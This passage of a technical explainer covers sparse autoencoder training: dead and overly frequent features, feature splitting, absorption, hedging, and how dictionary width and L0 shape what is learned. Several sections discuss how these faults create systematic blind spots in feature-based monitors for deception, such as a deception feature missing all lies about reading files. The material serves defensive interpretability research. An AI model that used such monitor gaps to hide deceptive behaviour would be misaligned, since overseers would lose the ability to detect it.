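Both are zero when the feature is off. This is usually harmless, because most features are off on most tokens and learn from the few on which they fire. A feature dies when it no longer fires on any token. In the worked example, "bluffing in a game" had an encoder bias of −2 and a value of 5 before ReLU. With a bias of −8, its value would be −1 and it would be off. If it were also off on every other activation in the training data, its gradient would always be zero and its weights would not change.

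In a TopK SAE, a feature can also die because its value, though positive on many tokens, is never among the $k$ largest. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that such features often revive, because the active features shrink during training and no longer keep them out of the top $k$. A feature whose value is always negative is harder to revive. In the many SAEs that subtract a learned bias from every activation before encoding it, such a feature fires again only if that shared bias moves far enough.

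### What makes death likelier

Some features are dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues split a feature's starting value into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, where $\mu$ is the average activation:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Suppose one entry of the activation is always close to 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts at −10 and never fires. With a weight of +0.01 it starts at +10 and fires on everything. The researchers measure the imbalance as $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. For randomly chosen weights, they derive the share of features that ReLU keeps off on all of 100,000 sample inputs:

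$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives almost no dead features at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$. The limit is 50%, because half of all random directions have a positive component along the average. TopK SAEs can have many more dead features, because the same $k$ features can be selected on every input. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 features, up to 99.2% are dead at the start of training.

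Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of starting death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for TopK. Starting the shared bias at the centre of the activations removes their constant part, which cut the starting death rate on the protein model ESM3 from 83% to nearly zero. Language models have a milder form of the problem, and Simon and colleagues trained an SAE without dead features on every one they tried. They add that a high learning rate or sparsity penalty can still kill features that start out alive.

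The L1 penalty does this through the gradient. A training step raises $z_i$ only if

$$2\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}) > \lambda$$

A feature that removes less error than this gets weaker each time it fires and may eventually stop firing. Early in training, when the directions are still close to random, many features remove too little error. Raising $\lambda$ slowly from zero gives them time to become useful. Gao and colleagues used this kind of warm-up instead of resampling (described below) for their ReLU SAEs on GPT-4.

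In a TopK SAE, a smaller $k$ lets fewer features activate on each input, so more features can end up dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained dictionaries of 9,216 features on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. The share of dead features was 4% at $k = 256$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 29% at $k = 64$.

Greater width has a similar effect, because more features share the same number of firings. With fewer than 300 features active per token, the average feature fired less than once in about 3,500 tokens in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and less than once in about 112,000 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Longer training could make up for this, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that the best use of a growing compute budget was to increase the number of features somewhat faster than the number of training steps. The effects of sparsity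 and width also compound. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found that dead features took much longer to revive in their sparsest SAEs, especially the wide ones, and that some of these SAEs never revived them all.

### What counts as dead

Anthropic's researchers counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. MacMillan and Ouellette used a window of 5 million activations. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, instead set a frequency cutoff of one firing per 10 million tokens.

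These rules sound similar but can classify the same feature differently. By the reasoning used earlier for missing concepts, a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a 90% chance in a sample of one million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that many of its "dead" features did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in the window.

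A looser frequency cutoff would greatly change the reported percentages of dead features. If Anthropic's researchers had called a feature dead when it fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, at least 91% of the 34 million features would count as dead instead of 65%. Fewer than 300 features are active per token, so at most 3 million (300 × 10,000) could fire often enough to count as alive. Most of the reclassified features would be working features that rarely fire.

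A rarely active feature that is flagged as dead may be one that a safety team needs. A perfect detector for something that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Any remedy for dead features could then overwrite it. A team that cares about rare behaviour should therefore test a flagged feature on examples of that behaviour before discarding it.

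### The remedies

Resampling, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2023, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the new direction from the activation with the largest error in the current batch, and turns resampling off when more than 80% of features are dead. Resampling can work well. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small four times during training and ended with about as few dead features as in their TopK SAEs. The drawbacks are that resampling changes the dictionary abruptly and adds settings to choose, including when to resample and how long a feature must be inactive before it is resampled.

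Tying the starting weights takes almost no extra work. The researcher sets each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, then lets training change them independently. This likely helps because a feature that fires at the start then adds a vector that points roughly towards the activation. If the two directions start out unrelated, a feature often fires on activations that its decoder direction points away from. Its contribution then increases the error, so gradient descent weakens the feature.

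Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep the two directions linked throughout. They require $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every feature, which they enforce by computing the encoder weights from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|_2^2}\,d_i$$

The method adds no settings to tune. It brought dead features close to zero in tests on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

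The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, called AuxK, gives dead features a task of their own. At each step, the SAE makes its normal reconstruction and computes the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then takes the dead features with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and uses only those to reconstruct the error:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_{\mathrm{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

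Here $z_{\mathrm{aux}}$ holds the activations of the selected dead features, and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. If the SAE in the worked example reconstructed (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0), the error would be (0, 0, 1). A dead feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) could reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.36, and the gradient would turn its direction towards (0, 0, 1), which the dictionary lacks. The extra calculation increases the compute required by about 10%.

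For the Gemini embeddings at $k = 64$, AuxK cut the share of dead features from 29.4% to 0.4%. It helps less with features whose values are always negative, because the auxiliary reconstruction also passes through ReLU and gives them no gradient. On ESM3, AuxK left about 25% of features dead, while centring the activations left almost none. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead features became more common when the SAEs were very sparse (an L0 of 15), even with an auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

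### Reported rates

| SAE | Width | Dead features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) | 1 million | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% |
| GPT-2 small, no remedies (Gao and colleagues) | 2 million | up to 90% |
| GPT-4, tied start and AuxK (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% |
| Small language models, standard ReLU (Brzozowski and Chung) | 4,096 | about 20% |
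| Small language models, aligned training (Brzozowski and Chung) | 4,096 | near zero |

The GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million live features, more than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was twice as wide. The two SAEs were trained on different models and differ in design, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference. But large dictionaries clearly don't have to have the high rates of dead features seen in early 2024. Even a narrow dictionary can lose many features under a plain ReLU design, as the 20% figure from 2026 shows.

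Newer SAE collections use training methods meant to prevent dead features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to a million features per SAE. Its training starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder and raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps.

### What a low dead fraction establishes

A low dead fraction shows that most of the dictionary is in use. This matters because how often a concept must occur before it is likely to get its own feature depends on the number of live features rather than the nominal width. When Anthropic's researchers rescaled their results by the number of live features, the curves for all three dictionaries roughly coincided. If every feature in the widest dictionary had been alive, and the revived features had learned new concepts, the threshold would have been near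 one occurrence in 34 million tokens rather than one in 12 million.

The finding rests on a fairly weak test of whether a concept "has a feature". The researchers gave Claude a prompt ending in the concept, had a model describe the five most active features, and asked a human rater whether any description singled out the concept. A feature could pass this test and still fail to activate on many other mentions of the concept. The concept frequencies were also rough because they came from word searches, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

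Reviving features seems to improve a dictionary. Simon and colleagues checked their ESM3 dictionaries against 187 known biological concepts, and counted a concept as captured if some feature detected it with few misses and few false alarms. With 8,192 features, the ordinary SAE captured 73 concepts and the centred one captured 127. The centred SAE still missed 60, so a low death rate does not guarantee that a dictionary captures the concept a safety team is looking for.

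A live feature can also be useless. Brzozowski and Chung found that many features in standard SAEs have nearly perpendicular encoder and decoder directions, and suspect that these features are artefacts of training. Dictionaries with frozen random parts can also have low dead rates.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists the absence of dead features as one of five necessary conditions for a good dictionary, along with completeness, sparsity, one concept per feature and no duplicates. These conditions can conflict if a dictionary has more features than there are concepts to find. The surplus features must then either stay dead or duplicate others, so reviving them all would make the dictionary more redundant. The SAE trained on Claude lacked features for some London boroughs, which suggests that SAEs on large models still have concepts left to find, but a narrow dictionary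 on a small model could be closer to running out.

### Features that fire too often

Some features have the opposite fault and fire on a large share of tokens. Activations with a large constant part produce both faults, since features that point against the average activation never fire and those that point along it always do. *Jumping Ahead* found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features firing on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The sparsest SAEs had almost no such features.

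Such a feature is a poor alarm, since one that fires on a random 10% of tokens will fire at least once in 99.5% of 50-token answers. It can also dominate explanations. Zhang and Wang measured the share of total feature activation on each input that came from an SAE's ten most frequent features. The median across their SAEs was 7.8%, although ten features make up at most 0.25% of a dictionary with 4,000 or more. In some SAEs, the share was over 30%. The features that contributed most activation were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

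Average interpretability scores can hide frequently firing features that are hard to interpret. For example, a dictionary might have 990 features that score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 1,000, and ten that score 0.2 and each fire on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89, but weighting each feature by how often it fires gives 0.32. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same objection to the plain average and explore frequency weighting as an alternative.

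A penalty on L0 does not by itself prevent high-frequency features, because one feature that fires on every token adds as much to L0 as a thousand features that each fire on one token in 1,000. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty on high-frequency features to Gemma Scope 2, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented them from forming. This penalty could also make it harder to represent real concepts that are present most of the time, such as the text being in English. An SAE that cannot give such a concept a frequent feature has to divide it among several rarer ones or leave it out.

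## How dictionary width splits and absorbs features

Widening a dictionary lowers reconstruction error and makes rare concepts more likely to get a feature. It also changes the features that a narrower dictionary had learned. A general feature that worked well in a dictionary of 16,000 features may split into several more specific ones in a dictionary of a million, or fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover.

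### What extra width does for reconstruction

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error that remains once training has converged. With $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ of them active on each token, the error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is one minus explained variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it is a floor that no amount of width removes. At $k = 32$ the formula reduces to

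$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

| Width | Error at $k = 32$ | Error at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| $2^{20}$ (about 1 million) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At $k = 32$, widening the dictionary 64-fold, from $2^{14}$ to $2^{20}$ features, raises explained variance from 0.49 to 0.64. The error floor limits explained variance to 0.80 at any width, and halving the error above that floor takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activation vector, because almost any dictionary can reconstruct a vector if enough features are active. Koriagin and colleagues' fit for Llama-3.1 8B, also with 32 active features, gives a similar limit of 0.76.

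Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from unstructured noise in the activations. *The Geometric Wall* proposes another possible cause, which is that activations lie on a curved surface that a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. The study refitted the law, without the floor term, at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The exponent on $n$, which reflects the benefit of extra width, varied a lot with depth. It was large at the first layers, dropped in the middle of the model and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, coming within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. Layers with more strongly curved activations gained less from width.

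Curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial datasets in which they could vary each separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error was left at the greatest width. The Gemma results are less clear because most layers had SAEs of only two widths, the study could fit a floor at only six layers, and the widest SAEs had probably trained too little. Even so, a law fitted at one layer seems to be a poor predictor of the width another layer needs.

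Lower error at greater width is weak evidence that the features have improved. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary provides more ways to describe each activation, so some of the drop would occur even if the features were no better.

### Feature splitting

Some of the extra features represent narrower versions of familiar concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that fires on words beginning with L. In one 16k Gemma Scope SAE, they found two, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". This is called feature splitting, and it becomes more common as the dictionary gets wider or the code gets sparser.

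Splits were counted by training a small classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Each classifier was scored by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Each added feature that raised F1 by more than 0.03 counted as a split. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, so it counted as a split.

Splitting does limited harm, because an overseer who knows about both halves can watch both, and the finer distinction is sometimes useful. The harm comes when the general concept no longer has its own feature. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrower feature still contains the punctuation direction as a component, but no feature in the dictionary fires on punctuation in general, though the language model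 may well use that concept.

### Absorption and the first-letter test

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature survives and looks intact. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letter of a word, which can be labeled automatically and with certainty. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word and found the SAE feature closest to each probe, but no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

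One SAE, at layer 3 with 16k features and an L0 of 59, had a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does when it fires.

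The researchers then deleted features one at a time while the model spelled "short". Deleting the "short" feature hurt the correct answer far more than deleting any other. After they removed the S component from that feature's direction, deleting what was left had no significant effect. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, and the dictionary had stored that information in the "short" feature.

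Training produces this arrangement because it lowers the loss. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Most S words produce the activation $u$, and "short" produces $u + v$. Let $\delta$ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
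| "short" | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

On the word "short", the general feature fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the activations sum to $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general feature is off. If decoder directions must have length 1, as they usually do, the specific feature has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to make up for its shorter direction. The sum then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, which is still a saving. In a TopK SAE there is no penalty to reduce, but complete absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, and the researchers saw the same pattern in a small BatchTopK test.

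More training can't be expected to fix absorption, because the SAE with the gap has the lower loss. The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one, but a looser relation is enough to cause absorption. In an artificial test where the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. In another test, where the strength of the general concept varied, its feature fired at 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength and switched off when the general one dropped to 0.75. An alarm set to trigger at half the feature's usual strength would have missed both cases in the second test.

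The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. To find the absorbed words for each letter, the researchers collect the correctly classified words on which the main feature does not activate or, if that feature has split, none of its parts activates. They then estimate how much deleting each active feature would change the model's output score. A word counts as absorbed if one feature's effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next largest and the similarity between that feature's direction and the probe is above 0.025.

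This measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores general features that fire weakly and cases in which several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. Still, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in the 65k dictionaries than in the 16k ones, and when fewer features were active.

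### What a monitor misses

An overseer usually judges a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For "starts with S", those would all be S words, and the feature would look perfect. The passages can't reveal that the feature fails to fire on "short", because they include only cases where it does fire. The other feature's label wouldn't help either, since a description like "the word short" doesn't indicate that the feature also encodes starting with S.

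The misses are also systematic, which matters for safety. Suppose a deception feature fires on 90% of the lies in a test set. If each lie had an independent 10% chance of being missed, the chance of missing five in a row would be one in 100,000. But if the missed 10% are all the lies about having read a file, because a file-reading feature has absorbed them, the deception feature would miss every such lie, however many the model told. On a test set with no lies about files, the feature's measured recall would have been 100%.

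A linear probe can help find such gaps. The team collects the cases that the probe flags and the feature doesn't, then sorts them by subject. If the misses cluster, the team can look for the absorbing feature and monitor it too. This method finds gaps only in the kinds of deception that the labelled examples include. A team with a good probe might also consider using it as the monitor instead.

No one knows how often absorption affects concepts like deception. First letters are an unusually tidy case because every word has exactly one, and thousands of specific words share each letter. Deception has vaguer boundaries, but it has specific kinds that nearly always occur with the general concept, which is all that absorption requires.

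### Narrow dictionaries merge concepts

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that a dictionary with too few features for the concepts in the data mixes correlated concepts into the same feature.

The simplest example has two concepts and one feature. The general concept $u$ occurs alone in 20% of activations and together with the specific concept $v$ in another 5%. If the feature's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $u$, tilting towards $v$, the average squared error is

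$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A feature that points exactly along $u$ has an error of 0.050. The lowest error, 0.038, comes at an angle of about 13°, where the feature contains roughly a quarter as much of $v$ as of $u$. An SAE trained on such data learned the same mixture. Squared error causes this mixing because it is lower when a feature partly captures both concepts than when it fully captures only one. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted feature fires no more often than the pure one.

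Features can also mix concepts that don't form a hierarchy. If two concepts tend to occur together, the feature for one includes some of the other, unless the sparsity penalty is strong and the correlation is weak. If they occur together less often than chance, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. The first kind of mixing could cause false alarms in a monitor. For example, a deception feature that includes some of "fraud" would fire a little on an honest news report about a fraud trial. The second kind could make the deception feature fire more weakly on real lies told in an unusual setting.

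Hedging is hard to measure in a real SAE because nobody knows the true concepts. The researchers copied each trained SAE, added 64 new features to the copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old feature had represented part of a concept that now has its own feature, its direction should shift along the new one. They measured that shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. In one example, the new feature fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that moved furthest away from it fired on the HTML attribute used for such links.

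Across widths from 128 to 65,536 features, hedging decreased as the dictionary widened and was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but every SAE showed some. Both language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, were small. A larger model presumably has more concepts to represent, so it may need a wider dictionary before hedging becomes mild.

### No width gives a canonical set

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that there is no right width at which the dictionary is simply the list of the model's concepts. They define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no member breaks down into others).

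Their test of completeness moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represented. On GPT-2 small, features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and the rest tended to worsen it. By that cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE, or 43%, had no counterpart in an SAE half as wide. (Bussmann and colleagues cite the same work but give the share as one-third.) One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure", and the narrower SAE reconstructed text containing that phrase unusually badly.

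The other 57% re-describe information that the smaller dictionary already captures. Some are splits, and others combine concepts that the smaller dictionary keeps apart. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square, or with nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The nine-feature version is sparser, so a wide dictionary tends to learn it even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

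Leask and colleagues tested how common such combinations are by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 features, and the second was trained to reconstruct each of their directions from about four of its own 2,304. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a much narrower SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

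The evidence that SAE dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are not atomic. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein feature distinctive is missing from the listed parts. Two concepts can also share a component without either being merely a combination of components. But incompleteness alone is a serious problem for safety work, because a dictionary with no feature for a behaviour at one width may have one when the width is doubled.

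### Two remedies and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs attack absorption through the training objective, which adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries, one for each width $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. (The full loss adds the usual term for dead features.) A general feature in an inner dictionary therefore has to fire even on cases that a specialist in an outer one covers.

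The second remedy leaves the dictionary flat and adds a penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, pair each feature $i$ with the feature $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and add

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\big)$$

to the loss. $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, set to zero if negative, and $Z_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ on every token in the batch. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ switches the penalty off for unrelated features.

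The new penalty sums each feature's L2 norm over the batch, which can reverse the ordinary L1 penalty's preference for absorption. Suppose 100 tokens in a batch contain a general concept at strength 1, and 20 of them also contain a specific one at strength 1. Without absorption, the two norms sum to $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{20} = 14.5$. With complete absorption, the general feature fires on only 80 tokens and the specific one fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on 20, so the sum rises to $\sqrt{80} + \sqrt{40} = 15.3$. The L1 penalty instead falls from 120 to 108 with absorption. The researchers prove that the new penalty discourages absorption under a condition on how strong the two concepts are, and the condition held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked.

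The comparison used Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active per token, with results averaged over five training runs. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of the features' activity.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to the nearest feature | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
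| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's next-token probabilities, where 0 is as bad as zeroing the activations and 1 is perfect. Matryoshka cut absorption by about four-fifths, but its shortfall from a perfect output score was about 6% larger than BatchTopK's. C2R cut absorption by about two-thirds without lowering the output score. Jin and colleagues call C2R the best method on absorption in one passage, but in their results Matryoshka did better here and on Llama-3-8B. C2R did better on Qwen3-8B, where absorption was already rare. Plain BatchTopK's absorption was 0.007 on Qwen, compared with 0.147 on Llama. Because absorption can differ this much between two models of the same size, a team should measure it on its own model before trying to reduce it.

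Bussmann and colleagues describe the increase in training time for Matryoshka as modest. Comparing every pair of 65,536 directions at every step would take a lot of compute, so C2R compares them in random blocks of 8,192, once every five steps. With this change, C2R adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE, which adds under 10%.

The less obvious drawback of Matryoshka is hedging. Its innermost dictionary is a very narrow SAE and mixes concepts as narrow SAEs do. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, and absorption subtracts some, so *Feature Hedging* tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a small artificial case, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the true concepts almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than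 either a standard or a Matryoshka SAE on several tests and kept absorption low. Heavier inner weights did better on one test, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and no single weight makes the two effects cancel for every feature. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features return in another training run, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

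Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R's penalty may suppress features that have similar directions but represent different concepts. "Deceiving" and "describing deception" could easily be such a pair, and a monitor needs to distinguish between them.

Both remedies may also work less well on rare concepts than the first-letter test suggests. Most first letters are common, so training a Matryoshka SAE favours putting them in an inner dictionary. A rare concept and its specialised versions may all end up in the outermost layer, which held half the features in this comparison, and the nested loss does not stop features in the same layer from absorbing one another. C2R compares tokens within a batch of 2,048, and a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens is absent from four batches out of five. Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption is worse for rarer letters, but even words beginning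 with Q are much more common than cases of a model lying about its work.

### Choosing a width

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. The right width depends largely on how rare and how general the concept is. A narrow topic such as nerve agents needs a wide dictionary, because a small one will probably have no feature for it, and a wide dictionary needs more unique training data. A broad behaviour such as deception is more at risk from splitting and absorption, so a moderate width or a Matryoshka SAE is the more sensible starting point, provided the dictionary isn't so narrow that hedging becomes the main problem. On Gemma-2-2B, that would mean staying well above 4,096 features.

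Wider dictionaries do better on some practical tasks and worse on others. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues looked for the single best feature for each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, and generally found better ones in wider dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, swapping one first-letter feature for another changed the model's spelling more reliably with a 16k dictionary than with a 65k one. Explained variance rises with width in both cases, so it can't show which width is better for a given task.

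A team that wants a detector can search dictionaries of two or three widths for candidate features and test them all on the same labelled examples, grouped by kind. It should then compare each feature's score on its worst kind and choose the feature with the highest. A feature that catches 85% of every kind of lie is a better monitor than one that catches 95% of lies overall but none of the lies about files.

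## How the sparsity setting changes what is learned

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0 as well as its width, and can set L0 either directly or through the strength of a penalty. L0 affects which features the SAE learns, and a low value can make all of them worse. Researchers long treated the choice as a trade-off between fewer features to read at a lower L0 and better reconstruction at a higher one.

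### Why a low L0 looked better

Researchers prefer sparse codes because superposition only works if few concepts are active at once. An SAE that uses hundreds of features for one token seems not to have found those concepts. Sparser SAEs also tend to have features that are easier to describe. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found the most interpretable features at an L0 between 20 and 200. Most researchers therefore worried about setting L0 too high rather than too low.

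Researchers compared sparse autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of features active per input, and preferred the design with the lowest curve. Such a plot shows how efficiently each design compresses activations, but it can't identify the right L0, because on a real model the error generally keeps falling as more features become active. The design with the lowest curve may also have learned the wrong dictionary, because at a low L0 the features that reconstruct best may not be the ones that match the model's concepts.

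### Toy models with a known L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this using artificial activations, for which every concept and the number active were known. The small model had five concepts with perpendicular directions. Each concept was present in 40% of activations, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

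A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts perfectly. The researchers then held a second SAE to an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK sets its budget across the whole batch. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point couldn't explain any errors. Training still moved it away from that dictionary. Besides the first concept's feature, the other four features each took on some of the first concept's direction, but none of one another's.

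When the other concepts instead tended to occur without the first, the four features took on a negative amount of it. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the features didn't mix them. Mixing got worse as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the features hardly resembled the concepts.

Negative mixing could be common in real dictionaries, because most pairs of subjects rarely come up together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter.

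Their larger model had 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs at three settings:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every concept.
- At 5, every feature was a mixture, and the features for common concepts were the worst.
- At 18, some features were mixtures, but many still matched a single concept.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. The researchers also built an SAE from the 50 true directions, and at the same L0 its error was 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two from a plot of error against sparsity would have rejected the one with the true directions.

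Setting L0 too low also did more lasting damage than setting it too high. The SAE still learned the right features when the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many features stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11. Starting high is therefore safer if L0 has to change during training.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

Hedging in narrow dictionaries comes from having too few features. A low L0 creates a similar pressure by limiting how many features can fire at once. Suppose concept A occurs alone in 40% of activations, A and concept B occur together in 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. Each has strength 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular, so the possible activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE can use only one of its two features at a time.

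In the correct dictionary, feature 1 points along A and feature 2 along B. This dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly. For (1, 1) it has to leave out one concept, so the squared error is 1. The average loss is 0.4.

If feature 1 tilts towards B so that it points along (0.6, 0.4), its direction scaled to length 1 is (0.83, 0.55). The best reconstruction of (1, 0) along this direction is (0.69, 0.46), and the best reconstruction of (1, 1) is (1.15, 0.77).

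| Activation | Share | Squared error, correct feature | Squared error, tilted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The tilted feature reconstructs inputs containing only A slightly less accurately, but it reconstructs inputs containing both concepts much more accurately, so it cuts the loss by more than half. Amplifying it to strengthen A would also add two units of B for every three of A.

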